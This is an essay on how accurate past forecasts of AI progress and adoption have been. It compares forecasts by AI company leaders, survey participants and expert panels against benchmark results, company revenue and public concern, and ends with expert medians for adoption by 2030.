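The leaders of AI companies have been more optimistic than the experts, and some were too optimistic. In December 2024, Elon Musk said it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. At the end of 2025, the best systems solved about 41% of FrontierMath and still failed at many ordinary tasks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made less extreme forecasts for 2026 and 2027, not all of which are due yet.

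Forecast accuracy has depended more on the subject than on the forecaster's expertise. Forecast dates for language, code and mathematics have mostly been too late, while those for games and robots have more often been too early. The 2016 respondents expected AI to match the best Putnam contestants in 2051 and to fold laundry by about 2022. They may have judged a task's difficulty by how hard people find it. Written mathematics suits machines because there is plenty of text to learn from and proofs are relatively easy to check.

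Forecasts for distant dates can miss by more years, but forecasts for the near future weren't reliably accurate. Some forecasts for the following year were proved wrong within weeks, as with LiveCodeBench Pro, and others were nearly perfect, as with FrontierMath in 2025. The difference may depend on the information people had. AI Digest gave participants recent scores on well-known tests that many of them already followed, while LiveCodeBench Pro offered a handful of problems and almost no history.

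### Capability and adoption

Epoch AI suggests that the AI Digest participants forecast real-world effects less accurately than benchmarks because they had less good data to extrapolate from. That would explain large errors, but not why the forecasts were too low for revenue and too high for public concern.

Participants in the AI Digest survey were probably more bullish about AI than nearly any other group, yet they expected about half the revenue that the companies earned. This doesn't fit the common idea that forecasters overrate how quickly people will take up a technology. Impressive test results may still not translate into useful products in many workplaces, but customers were paying for AI products faster than the participants had predicted.

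Spending on a technology, using it for most of one's work and worrying about it politically are all signs that it has spread, but they grew at different speeds. A company can buy AI services for its programmers within a week, but reorganising a hospital around them takes years, and voters may still name prices or immigration as the main problem. Forecasters who treat all three as "impact" will probably underestimate spending and overestimate political concern.

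Most of the expert panel's adoption forecasts are for 2030. The median expert expects generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by then, up from about 4% in late 2024, and self-driving cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips, up from 0.27%. The self-driving forecast depends on the cars working safely in traffic and on regulators' permission, so it could quite possibly be wrong in the opposite direction from the revenue forecast.
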